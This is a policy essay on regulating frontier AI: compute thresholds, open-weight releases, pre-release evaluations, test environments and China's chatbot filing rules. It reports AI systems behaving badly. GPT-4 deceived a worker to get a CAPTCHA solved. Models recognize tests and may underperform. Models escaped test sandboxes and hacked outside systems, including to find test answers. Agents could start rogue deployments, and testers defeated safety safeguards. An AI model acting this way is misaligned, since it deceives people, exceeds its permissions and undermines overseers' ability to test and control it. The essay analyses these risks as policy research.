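Heim and Koessler (2024) make the best case for these thresholds in *Training Compute Thresholds*. They argue that compute is the best first filter because a regulator can use it before a model exists. A developer chooses the number of parameters and tokens in advance and has to reserve the chips. Training the largest Llama 3 model would take about 69 days on 16,000 Nvidia H100 chips, each performing 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second. A run of that size has to be planned, so the developer can notify the government before it begins.

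Models trained with more compute tend to be more capable, so a developer that cuts compute to stay below a compute threshold will usually get a weaker model. A high threshold also spares small developers, because they can't afford enough compute to reach it.

Heim and Koessler think compute is a poor measure of danger. They would use it to decide which developers must notify the government and test their models, then base the required safeguards on the test results. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) also concludes that compute may work best as a cheap first screen, if governments use it at all.

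Both list outside verification among compute's advantages, but governments have made little use of it. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that the major compute rules rely on developers' own figures, with no independent technical check. A cloud provider could confirm how many chip hours a customer used, but this would not work for Google, Meta or xAI, which train models in their own data centers.

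### More capability from less training

A fixed compute threshold can quickly become outdated. In February 2023, Meta reported that its 13-billion-parameter LLaMA model beat GPT-3 on most benchmarks. Meta trained the model on a trillion tokens, which took about 8 × 10²² operations, a quarter of GPT-3's compute.

Anson Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that the compute needed to reach a given level of language performance had halved about every eight months since 2012. At that rate, matching a December 2023 model trained with 10²⁵ operations would take about 4 × 10²³ operations in December 2026. That is less than Meta used to train LLaMA 65B, and far below any threshold in force. The estimate is uncertain, but even if compute needs halved every 14 months, matching the model would take under 2 × 10²⁴ operations.

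A single compute threshold cannot account for both better algorithms and larger training runs. Better algorithms are a reason to lower the threshold, since smaller training runs can produce the same capabilities. But the compute used in frontier training runs has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks them. As chips get cheaper, more developers cross any fixed threshold, including some whose models are no longer unusual, which is a reason to raise it.

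Distillation, in which a developer trains a weaker model on many answers written by a stronger one, saves even more compute. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter model from Alibaba on 800,000 examples, most of them generated by DeepSeek's R1. The resulting model beat OpenAI's o1-mini on several mathematics and coding tests. If the examples averaged 5,000 tokens, one pass through them took about 8 × 10²⁰ operations, or roughly 0.02% of the compute Alibaba used for the original training.

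Laws also have to specify which stages of training count. Heim and Koessler wanted to count only pre-training. They reported that fine-tuning usually added about 1% to a model's compute, and at most about 14%. They also reported that fine-tuning and similar improvements could raise capability by as much as a fivefold to twentyfold increase in training compute would. Their advice is now outdated because developers also train models at length by rewarding correct solutions to mathematics and programming problems. xAI indicated in July 2025 that it had used about as much compute on this stage for Grok 4 as on pre-training. The EU counts the compute used for pre-training, fine-tuning and generating synthetic data, which suits such models better.

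Training compute still leaves out the compute a model uses to answer questions. Suppose a model writes a working exploit in 5% of attempts, and a program can check whether each one works. A user who pays for 60 attempts has about a 95% chance of getting at least one working exploit (1 − 0.95⁶⁰). Training compute is the same whether the user pays for one attempt or 60. *Beyond Training* (2026) suggests that repeated attempts and longer reasoning might let a model trained with 10²⁴ operations do what would otherwise take 10²⁶. That hundredfold saving is an illustration rather than a measurement, and it will be smaller for tasks where nobody can easily tell good answers from bad ones.

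Caputo (2025) warned in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* that these changes could undermine laws built around a few companies with enormous training runs. Many more developers might reach the frontier if they could improve models in other ways. This has not happened at the very top, partly because the newer methods also need many chips. But DeepSeek built R1 on a model that took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations to train, a third of the EU threshold, and R1 came close to the best American reasoning models of its day.

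### How many models are above each threshold?

Epoch AI has identified 33 models trained with at least 10²⁵ operations and another 22 that might have been. Its list stops in mid-2025 and counts a model and its fine-tuned versions as one. Only two models on the list have estimates above 10²⁶, xAI's Grok-3 (4.6 × 10²⁶) and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 (1.5 × 10²⁶, which Epoch marks as speculative). xAI later trained Grok 4 with about 5 × 10²⁶ operations.

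Many of these figures are educated guesses, because developers stopped publishing the real ones. Where it could, Epoch inferred a language model's compute from its benchmark scores, a method that was off by an average factor of 2.2 when tested on models whose compute was known. This uncertainty matters for models near the threshold, such as Inflection-2.5. Its developer said it had used 40% of GPT-4's compute, which would be 8.4 × 10²⁴ by Epoch's estimate for GPT-4. Epoch instead put the figure at 10²⁵, because the model outperformed an earlier Inflection model that had used that much. A regulator with the power to demand the real figures could apply a threshold much more easily.

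The best guide to the number at the end of 2026 is Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025). Its central forecast is about 10 notable models above 10²⁶ by the start of 2026, 30 by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. The range for 2027 is 10 to 80. If 20 new models crossed the threshold in a year and each review took three months, examiners would have about five models under review at a time. A well-staffed agency could manage that, but not the workload implied by the 2030 forecast.

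The EU's problem is more urgent because its threshold is ten times lower. The European Commission made reviewing the threshold one of its priorities for 2026, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) reported that by April, experts and EU governments had urged an update but the Commission had not committed to one. It also reported that tens of models were expected to pass the threshold in the coming months.

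### Capability, revenue and users

A law could use some other measure, but each has its own gaps:

| Basis | When a regulator can know it | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Before training | Efficient models and heavy use of compute after training |
| Compute adjusted for better algorithms | Before training, roughly | No agreed way to measure the adjustment |
| Capability | Once there is a model to test | Capabilities that the tests do not reveal |
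| The developer's revenue | Before training | Dangerous models from small or new companies |
| Number of users | After release | Severe misuse by a few people |

Capability is closest to what lawmakers care about, and in 2026 the US government adopted a classified capability test to define a "covered frontier model". But a rule based on a capability test cannot require notice before training, because there is no model to test yet. Heim and Koessler suggest combining measures, such as compute with capability tests to find the most capable models, or compute with user numbers to find the most widely used.

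A developer's revenue indicates whether it can afford to comply, but is a poor guide to how dangerous its models are. DeepSeek grew out of a Chinese hedge fund and could train a leading model before it had much revenue from AI. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* considers general tests based on the developer undesirable. California's legislature nevertheless included a revenue test alongside the compute threshold in SB 53.

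The AI Act lets the Commission designate a model below the threshold as a systemic risk, using criteria such as the size or quality of the dataset, the number of parameters and the number of registered users, according to the law firm Quinn Emanuel. In principle, this could cover an efficient model like R1, though officials would have to notice the model first. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, warns companies that the act may also cover models they never release to the public.

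### The LLaMA leak

On February 24, 2023, Meta announced LLaMA and offered the parameters to approved researchers, who had to agree not to use them commercially. About a week later, someone posted a link to the files on the message board 4chan, and anyone could download them. Meta asked websites to take down copies, but people kept sharing the files.

Within two weeks of the leak, a programmer had made the smaller versions run on an ordinary laptop, and a Stanford team had turned the smallest into a chatbot called Alpaca for less than $600. Most of that money went to generating 52,000 training examples with one of OpenAI's models, which made Alpaca an early case of cheap distillation. The team soon took its public demonstration offline, citing cost and the chatbot's false or offensive answers, but others could still repeat the work.

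In June, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley wrote to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg. They said Meta had released LLaMA with too few protections and should have expected the leak. They asked how Meta had assessed the risks, and warned of fraud, malware and harassment. As an example, they wrote that LLaMA produced a note from someone pretending to be a person's son and asking for money, while ChatGPT refused. Meta released Llama 2 the following month, this time letting anyone download it and most companies use it commercially.

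A licensing law with either compute threshold would not have covered LLaMA, because training the largest version took only 5.5 × 10²³ operations, about an eighteenth of the EU threshold. The senators' example was weak, since a scammer can write such a note without help. Their better argument was that Meta meant to choose who got the model but lost that control within days.

### A release that nobody can undo

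In *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) made the fullest case that year for keeping some future models closed. They accepted that open-source software had done far more good than harm, and thought the models of the time were arguably not yet capable enough to pose the most extreme risks. But they expected some future models to be too dangerous to publish, at least at first.

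Seger and colleagues argue in part that a developer's safeguards do not last once a model is published. Anyone with some skill can train a model to stop refusing harmful requests. Palisade Research did this to a version of Llama 2 in 2023 for less than $200. People can also fine-tune a model to add dangerous skills, so tests on the original may not show what modified copies will do. Seger and colleagues therefore wanted developers to assess how others might alter a model before deciding whether to publish it.

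Seger and colleagues also expected attackers to gain more than defenders. In ordinary open-source software, a volunteer who finds a flaw can often write a repair that other users install. Flaws in a model are harder to understand and repair, and a criminal who benefits from one has good reason to keep the old version. As alternatives, they proposed releasing models in stages and giving researchers and auditors deeper access to models that stay on the developer's servers.

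The case on the other side rests on marginal risk. Bommasani, Kapoor and colleagues (2023), in *Considerations for Governing Open Foundation Models*, a Stanford policy brief, asked how much danger open models add compared with closed models or with older technology such as search engines. They went through the main threats:

| Threat | Evidence in December 2023 | Where defenses might work better |
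|---|---|---|
| Disinformation | No evidence that open models made people more susceptible to it; spreading it is harder than writing it | Social media platforms |
| Biological weapons | Weak, since the same information was on Wikipedia and in scientific reports, and laboratory work remained hard | Checks on people who buy genetic material |
| Cyberattacks | Models could speed up attacks but also help defenders find flaws | Better tools for finding flaws |
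| Targeted scam emails | The attached malware does the damage, and the text is usually harmless | Email filters, browsers and operating systems |
| Voice-cloning scams | Real cases, but no proof that they worked better than older scams | Unclear, though closed services can trace users |
| Sexual images of children or of people who did not consent | Documented harm from open image models | Possibly the platforms that host models and images |

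The last row is the strongest evidence of harm, and it is also evidence against compute thresholds. Image models need so little compute to train that a compute-based license would not cover them. According to Epoch AI, even Stable Diffusion 3, a later open image model, used less than 10²³ operations, under a hundredth of the EU threshold.

Bommasani and colleagues also list benefits that a restriction would put at risk. Open models let small companies build products without depending on a large developer, and they let outside researchers examine how a model works. Making developers liable for every later use of their models would burden open developers most, because they cannot control what people do with the models.

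The biology row has held up fairly well. In the 2025 laboratory trial with 153 novices, even the best closed models gave at most a modest advantage. The cyberattack row has looked weaker since Claude Mythos. Anthropic could let defenders use that model first, but if a developer published the weights of an equally capable one, attackers and defenders would get it on the same day.

Marginal risk is the right comparison, but regulators can misuse it by comparing each model only with the one before. Suppose an amateur has a 2% chance of completing some dangerous task, and each of ten releases raises it by one percentage point. Each release looks nearly harmless, yet the chance ends up at 12%. The comparison also misses any risk added after release day, and people can improve an open-weight model for years with better fine-tuning, tools and prompts.

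### What the US government concluded

Biden's executive order asked the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Commerce Department, to settle the matter. In February 2024, the agency published *Dual Use Foundation Artificial Intelligence Models with Widely Available Model Weights*, a request for public comments on questions including whether 10²⁶ operations would remain a useful threshold. It received 332 responses.

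The resulting report, NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), appeared that July and adopted the marginal-risk approach. It found too little evidence either to restrict open models or to rule out restrictions later. The agency advised the government to collect evidence, compare it with agreed warning signs and act if the risks grew, possibly by limiting access to models.

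NTIA agreed with Seger and colleagues that a developer cannot withdraw published weights. Its example was the French company Mistral, which released a model through BitTorrent, a file-sharing system with no central server to shut down. NTIA also conceded that, under its own plan, evidence that would justify a restriction might appear only after someone had developed or released the dangerous model.

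The agency recommended that the government measure how long open models take to match the best closed ones, which could partly solve that problem. If open models trail by eight months, a dangerous capability will usually appear first in a model that its developer can still control. Officials then have about eight months to warn defenders and decide what to do. This depends on the government learning what the closed model can do, which is a strong argument for giving it information about models before release, even for people who oppose licensing. It also assumes that the leading developers keep their best models closed.

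### Models made abroad

How much time officials have now depends largely on Chinese developers, because the best open-weight models are Chinese. DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, four months after OpenAI previewed its first reasoning model, o1. Epoch AI (2026) describes Chinese open-weight models as closing in on American frontier models released months before. On one index that combines many benchmarks, Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months between 2023 and the start of 2026, with a gap of four to 14 months. They were still some months behind in late 2026.

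If that average applied to computer security, an open-weight equal of Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, would arrive around November 2026, with a range of August 2026 to June 2027. Benchmarks may understate the gap, because developers can tune their models to do well on popular tests. Open-weight models may also take more or less time than average to match a new skill.

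American companies have good reasons to use Chinese open models, which are free to download and easy to customize. Airbnb's chief executive, Brian Chesky, said in October 2025 that the company relied heavily on Alibaba's Qwen for customer service. Cursor and Thinking Machines both trained Kimi K2.5 further. Martin Casado of Andreessen Horowitz estimated in 2025 that 20% to 30% of the startups pitching to his firm used open models, and that about 80% of those used Chinese ones, which would be roughly a fifth of all the startups it saw. Startups seeking investment are not typical of American business, and wider use is hard to count because a company can run a downloaded model without telling anyone.

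An American release rule could do little before a Chinese model came out. The developer would not have to file a report with the American government or wait for a permit, and American officials would get the model when everyone else did. In September 2025, CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing body, published an evaluation of three DeepSeek models that were already public. When CAISI used a common technique for getting around safeguards, the most secure of the three complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models tested. DeepSeek had no duty to fix this, and a fix would not have changed the copies people already had.

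The government has more power over use at home. It could bar American companies from building products on an unapproved model, or cloud providers from hosting it. NTIA notes that large or heavily used models are more likely to run in commercial data centers, which makes legal orders more effective. Kimi K2.5 has about a trillion parameters in total, so running it well takes a server with several expensive chips. A domestic ban would apply to Airbnb and Cursor, and could limit common flaws in popular products. It would do little to stop a criminal group from running the model on its own server in another country.

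Chip export controls affect foreign developers earlier, during training. Since 2022, the United States has restricted sales of its most advanced AI chips to China, which makes large training runs there slower and more expensive. But these controls have the same weakness as compute thresholds, because DeepSeek and Moonshot, the developer of Kimi, built strong models with less than 10²⁵ operations of pre-training.

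If the US government refuses to let an American company publish a model's weights, and a Chinese developer publishes an equally capable model seven months later, the refusal has delayed the release of a model that capable by about seven months. The delay could be very valuable if software makers use it to fix their products. If nobody uses it, the main effect is that American companies build on the Chinese model instead.

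## Can tests before release show what a government needs to know?

A government that has access to a model before release still has to find out whether the model is dangerous. Its main tool is the capability evaluation, a test of what a model can do, including harmful things its developer did not intend. These tests are good at finding dangerous abilities and flaws that can be fixed, but much worse at showing that a model is safe.

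### How a capability evaluation works

Suppose officials worry that criminals will use a new model to break into company networks. They can't let the model attack a real company, so they need a substitute. A typical evaluation goes like this:

1. The testers choose a harm that is specific enough to test, such as an unskilled attacker taking over a company's network.
2. They build tasks that stand for it. In a "capture the flag" task, they hide a string of characters in a deliberately flawed computer system, and the model has to break in to get it. A program checks the answer.
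3. They try hard to draw out the ability, which researchers call elicitation. They ask the developer for a version without safeguards, give it the tools a hacker would use, rewrite the instructions and allow many attempts.
4. They compare the result with a baseline, such as the score of a human expert, an older model or people working without AI.
5. They judge whether the difference matters, ideally against a standard they set before seeing the result.

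The choice of task can make a model look more dangerous than it is. The models that outscored experts on written biology tests in 2025 gave beginners at most a modest advantage in a real laboratory. If testers fail to draw out a model's full abilities, it looks safer than it is.

### Why a pass is weaker evidence than a fail

A model that breaks into the test network shows testers that it can, but a model that fails may either lack the ability or have an ability the testers missed.

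Suppose a model succeeds in 0.5% of attempts. Testers who make 100 attempts have a 61% chance of seeing no success (0.995¹⁰⁰), while criminals who make 1,000 attempts have a 99% chance of at least one. After 100 failures, the testers can be 95% confident only that the success rate is below about 3%, and only for the instructions and tools they tried.

Tests can underestimate a model's abilities if they limit how many tokens it can process. AISI researchers reported in 2026 that raising the limit from 10 million to 100 million tokens per attempt improved models' results on simulated attacks by up to 59%.

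A pass should reassure officials more when the tests are more likely to catch the danger. If officials think there is a 20% chance that a model has some dangerous ability, a pass lowers that chance to 7% if the tests would reveal the ability 70% of the time, but only to 15% if they would reveal it 30% of the time. Officials rarely know how likely the tests are to reveal it.

Tests also stop showing how much better a new model is once models get nearly everything right. Most of Anthropic's tests of whether Claude Opus 4.6 could work autonomously had reached that point by February 2026, so the company relied on a survey of 16 staff members. The nonprofit METR concluded in its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic had not adequately supported its claim of very low risk. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model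 capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities models need for AI research are also getting harder to measure.

### From GPT-4 to the joint tests of 2024

The outside tests of GPT-4 had several of these weaknesses. The Alignment Research Center, whose testing team later became METR, could not fine-tune the model and never got the version that OpenAI released, which could handle longer texts and solve some problems better. The center's conclusion that GPT-4 probably could not copy itself and gather resources was therefore about a slightly different model. The limited access does not weaken another finding, that GPT-4 told a hired worker it had poor eyesight so that the worker would solve a puzzle meant to keep out bots.

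The joint British and American tests of 2024 were limited too, and both agencies described them as preliminary work done with limited time and resources. OpenAI's o1 solved 18 of 40 public hacking challenges, while the best older model solved 14. That difference would have been weak grounds for blocking o1. The American testers also got past the built-in safeguards of an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet in most cases, using methods that were already public.

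### What government testers found in 2025 and 2026

By December 2025, AISI had two years of results to compare. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* includes these changes:

| Test | Earlier result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity tasks at apprentice level | Just over 10% solved, early 2024 | 50% solved, 2025 |
| Software tasks that take a person an hour | Under 5% solved, late 2023 | Over 40% solved, 2025 |
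| Simplified tasks needed for a model to copy itself | 5% solved, 2023 | 60% solved, 2025 |
| Time experts needed to defeat a model's biological safeguards | 10 minutes | More than 7 hours, on a model released six months later |

AISI found a way past the safeguards of every system it tested, although the best safeguards took far more work to bypass. Trends like these are more reliable than a single test result, because many of a test's faults affect old and new models alike. The trends can help a government prepare even if no individual result would justify blocking a release.

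But trends can fail to predict a jump. In AISI's 32-step simulated attack on a corporate network, the average number of steps completed rose from 1.7 for GPT-4o in August 2024 to 9.8 for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. Claude Mythos Preview, which came two months later, completed the whole attack.

The American testers at CAISI also have access to models before release, under agreements signed in May 2026 with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI and earlier ones with OpenAI and Anthropic. The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models* reports that CAISI had run more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models, and that developers supplied versions with weaker safeguards. According to NIST, the standards agency that houses CAISI, the agreements also cover testing after release.

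Testing after release is valuable, as tests of OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent showed in 2025. CAISI studied the product before its launch, then attacked the released version and found two flaws. An attacker could combine them with a trick for misleading the agent to take over a session in which it was acting for a user. The attack worked about half the time, and OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. AISI sent the company more than a dozen reports of weaknesses in its biological safeguards. Neither agency needed the power to block a release to get these repairs, because OpenAI wanted them too.

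Outsiders can check little of this work. AISI wrote in *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* that it had mostly shared its results within government and with the companies.

### Short tests of changing products

Testers of GPT-4 had about six months. In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had given staff and outside groups only days to test some of its newer models. Automated hacking tasks can be run in a few days, but the most informative tests take longer. The laboratory trial with 153 novices took eight weeks, too long even for the 30-day review the US government introduced in 2026.

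Testers also depend on the developer for access to the model, a version without safeguards and often permission to publish. This arrangement proved fragile for AISI when the US government asked American developers to hold back new models. A law could guarantee access, but officials would still need the developer's help to get the best performance out of an unfamiliar model.

Developers keep changing their products after release. In April 2025, an OpenAI update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, made it flatter users and endorse bad ideas. OpenAI withdrew the update within days. No test at the model's launch in May 2024 could have caught this fault, because it did not exist yet. New tools can matter even more, because they may let a model that could only write text send emails or run programs. A government that relies on testing therefore has to decide which changes require a new test.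 Requiring one for every update would prevent quick repairs, but never requiring one would let a developer get a modest product approved and then upgrade it.

### Models that recognize a test

Volkswagen sold about 11 million diesel cars with software that detected official emissions tests and ran the engine more cleanly during them. Regulators approved the cars for years, and researchers exposed the difference only by measuring emissions on the road. Volkswagen's engineers programmed this deliberately, but a language model might learn to behave differently when tested without anyone intending it.

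Models can often distinguish tests from real use. Joe Needham and colleagues reported in 2025 that Gemini 2.5 Pro, given one transcript from a test and one from real use, identified the test about 83% of the time. Their human comparison group did so 92% of the time. In Anthropic's own audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5 that year, about 13% of transcripts included a remark by the model that it might be in a test.

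A model that recognizes a test does not necessarily cheat on it. AISI found that models could deliberately do badly when told to, but according to a summary by the law firm CMS, the institute had no evidence by late 2025 that they did so on their own. The danger is probably greater for tests of behavior than for tests of ability, because a model can hide bad behavior just by behaving well while it is watched, whereas hiding an ability requires it to fail on purpose, and convincingly, over many tasks.

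METR (2026) warned in its March review of Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6 that the results might be weaker because the model could recognize tests. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists as a limitation that models may recognize tests more often than the company believes. Testers can respond by making tests resemble real work and by checking what models do in actual use, as the researchers who caught Volkswagen did when they measured its cars' emissions on the road.

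### What METR could conclude about Anthropic

Anthropic's August report covered the models the company had by July 15, including Model 2, an internal model it did not plan to release. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the company raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophe from misalignment from "very low" to "low". Misalignment means that a model pursues aims its developer did not intend.

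In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's view of that estimate in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, which contained material the public had not seen. Their best guess was that the risk was low, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They did not think Anthropic's training or safeguards did much to establish this. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that the same methods would detect a higher risk. Examples missing from the public version also suggested to them that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than outsiders would think.

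If a model is safe mainly because it is not very capable, the next model may not be safe. A regulator who treated METR's agreement as a pass would have missed the most useful part of the review.

METR had much deeper access for a separate assessment in November of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. The company shared a private version of its risk report and extensive internal data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that catastrophic risk had been low in July, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025.

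Deeper access let METR challenge Anthropic's assessment of its position, which METR could not have done by testing a finished model. But even Anthropic's researchers saw several plausible interpretations of much of the evidence. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to keep it from other developers, so readers have to trust METR. A government office with proper security could read that evidence in full.

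More access would not make up for gaps in the science, though. Cotra (2026) points out in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that nobody has a settled method for measuring whether a model might try to undermine human control. Companies report scores on alignment tests, but training may simply have taught their models to do well on those tests.

### Agents that got out of their tests

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models, including its flagship, Sol, had broken out of a secure test environment. The Next Web reports that the models used a previously unknown flaw in another company's software to reach the internet, then hacked into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, to look for the hidden answers to their own test.

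Days later, Anthropic reported that Claude models had gained unauthorized access to the systems of three outside organizations during cybersecurity tests. It found a fourth case in August. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that one outside partner had built all four tests. The instructions described a simulation with no internet connection, but a configuration mistake had given the models internet access.

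The fourth incident, which involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, happened in January and went unnoticed for about seven months. Anthropic's first search covered roughly 141,000 transcripts and missed it. The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious.

An incident also occurred in government testing, when the UK AISI gave Claude Mythos 5 a task on a simulated network and deliberately left the model's internet access on, as AISI normally did then. In nine of 43 runs (21%), the model took actions beyond the test that affected real people and organizations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). AISI no longer allows internet access by default in such tests.

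In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic attributed the incidents to poor operational security and to two faults in its models: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. It had also sent Congress a letter calling the incidents "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration", which it later walked back, according to Nathan Calvin's criticisms in Mowshowitz (2026), *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. The models' behavior needs its own explanation, because a bad configuration can explain how a model reached the internet but not why it attacked what it found there.

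These incidents show a conflict between thorough capability testing and safety. To find out what a model can do, testers have to run it without safeguards and give it strong tools and a difficult goal, all of which make an escape more harmful. A law that requires more testing without requiring secure test environments could therefore increase the danger that the tests are supposed to measure.

### The EU's research exemption

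The EU's AI Act does not apply to research, testing or development on a model before it goes on the market. Lawmakers wanted to let researchers experiment without the duties that come with selling a product. The exemption does not cover testing "in real world conditions", but the act defines such testing as a planned trial of a system for its intended purpose, which does not fit a model's accidental escape well.

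The Commission's AI Office asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information in October, after deciding that the documents they had volunteered were insufficient. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reports that the office asked leading developers whether their models run in environments the models cannot escape. It also asked about outside evaluation and how developers monitor the use of their models.

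Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) describes a legal dispute over whether the EU's AI Act applies when a model escapes during testing, and Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) relays it in detail. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, said that the act "very clearly doesn't apply to the development and testing activity" and thought it a stretch to claim that a company had put an agent into service because the agent escaped. An unnamed Commission official replied that the office would not enforce the act in the testing phase, but that the act applied once an escaped model affected the EU market. The Commission compares such an escape to a virus escaping from a laboratory.

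The comparison is a better argument for regulating such tests than evidence that this act regulates them. The Commission has a stronger argument in the act's text, which requires developers of the most powerful models to reduce systemic risks that may come from the models' "development" as well as their sale or use. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* lists loss of control among those risks. A company could answer that the duty begins only when the particular model goes on the market.

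Even if the Commission wins, its interpretation would let it act only after a model had escaped and done damage in Europe, and would not let officials inspect the test environment beforehand. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Commission may open formal investigations in December or January, although the Commission said it was still assessing the companies' replies.

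### Oversight of training and internal use

If a model can do harm during testing, a first check at public release comes too late. Some models are never released. Anthropic could use Model 2 for its own work indefinitely without triggering a rule about release.

Companies give their internal agents real responsibilities. Between February 16 and March 16, 2026, METR examined agents in use inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. It concluded that the agents plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", which METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes as a group of agents running autonomously without human knowledge. The word "minimal" is important because starting such a group is much easier than keeping it running once people look for it.

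A company may also use its models internally without the safeguards on its public product. The Next Web reports that Anthropic's filters against biological weapons did not cover 133 million chats with contractors in the eleven months ending in April 2026. Testers who examined only the public version would have found the filters working.

Governments could require developers to take several steps before releasing a model: file reports before training, as some of the 2023 proposals recommended, test the model at set points during training, and get an outside review before giving it wide access to their own systems. Anthropic already has an internal review at that last stage. In September 2026, Dario Amodei also promised to give outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an Anthropic employee's, comparing them to the supervisors who work inside banks.

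The practical objection is that a training run has no obvious moment for an inspection. It produces many intermediate versions, and developers have to use a model to discover what it can do. Requiring a permit for every version would delay all of this work, including safety research. Lawmakers could exempt small, well-contained experiments and require a review when a company wants to let a model change important code, run thousands of agents or work without close supervision. That line would be difficult to draw, but it would match the danger more closely than a rule based on the product's launch date.

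An inspector who follows a training run learns far more about a company's methods than one who tests the finished model, so a leak would do more damage. The inspector would also have to detect internal use that the company chose not to declare, which would require access to its computing records or help from whistleblowers.

Voluntary inspection can also leave inspectors too weak or too close to a company to check it. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR has too few staff and too many personal ties to the industry, and that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority it grants. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees. AI inspectors would need legal protection similar to that of government bank supervisors, whom a bank can't dismiss after a critical report.

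## What happens when a government decides which models are released?

Since August 2023, China's government has decided which chatbots its public may use, under written rules that deal mostly with what the chatbots say. The United States began making similar decisions in June 2026 because officials feared cyberattacks, and it had no law written for the purpose. Chinese developers can look up the pass mark their chatbots have to reach, but the US administration has not published an equivalent.

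### China's filing system

The Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, issued the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services with six other agencies in July 2023. Under Article 17, providers of services that can influence public opinion or mobilize people must carry out a security assessment and file details of their algorithms with the government. Regulators apply this requirement to almost any chatbot open to the public, but companies can develop models for research or for their own use without filing. The April 2023 draft would have required an assessment of every public service.

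A provider sends its application to the CAC's office in its province. The file includes a report on the provider's own safety tests, the test questions, its rules for labeling training data, a list of blocked keywords and the terms of service. Provincial officials test the chatbot themselves and pass the file to the national office. A company that builds on someone else's approved model can usually complete a simpler local registration.

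A government standards committee set out the tests in *Basic Security Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Service* (2024), which became the basis of a national standard in 2025. It lists 31 risks. Eight are violations of "core socialist values", such as inciting people to overthrow the state. The others cover discrimination, unfair business practices, violations of people's rights and unreliable answers in sensitive fields such as medicine. The main pass marks are:

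| What the provider samples | Pass mark |
|---|---|
| At least 1,000 questions covering the 31 risks | At least 90% of answers acceptable |
| At least 300 questions the chatbot should refuse | At least 95% refused |
| At least 300 questions the chatbot should answer | No more than 5% refused |
| At least 4,000 items of training data, checked by people | At least 96% acceptable |

The questions a chatbot should answer include some about China's political system and history, so a provider can't pass by making it refuse every political question.

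These tests are statistically quite reliable. With 1,000 questions, a chatbot that answers acceptably 92% of the time has about a 99% chance of reaching the 90% mark, while one that does so 88% of the time has about a 3% chance. The tests work because officials care about typical answers and know which answers they want. Neither condition holds for a test of whether a model could help someone build a weapon, where a single success in thousands of attempts may matter.

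The 2024 document tells providers to watch for models that could deceive people, copy themselves or help make biological weapons, but it sets no test for any of these. Passing the review is therefore weak evidence that a model resists misuse. DeepSeek's chatbot operates legally in China, although CAISI found the company's models easy to misuse in 2025 tests.

The CAC had registered 302 services by the end of 2024, 238 of them that year, and more than 700 by the end of 2025. In 2025 it registered more than one new service a day on average, which no agency could do if it examined each model the way METR examined Anthropic's. The CAC can register this many because providers run standard tests themselves.

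Less is known about delay and cost, because the CAC does not publish how long its reviews take or how many applicants fail. Baidu unveiled its Ernie chatbot in March 2023 but opened it to the general public only on August 31, when the first group of approved services launched. The review was shorter than that five-and-a-half-month wait, since the rules had taken effect only two weeks before the launch. In 2024 an employee of a company in Hangzhou told the Financial Times that its model had failed the first time for unclear reasons and that the whole process had taken months. The Wall Street Journal reported the same year that companies were preparing 20,000 to 70,000 test questions, though the official minimum was 2,000. A large company can handle that work much more easily than a startup can.

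The filing system has not stopped Chinese developers from building strong models such as DeepSeek's R1. But it regulates services offered to the public in China, so it does little to restrict a developer that trains a model or publishes its weights for the rest of the world. It mostly disadvantages Chinese users, who get new services later and receive censored answers.

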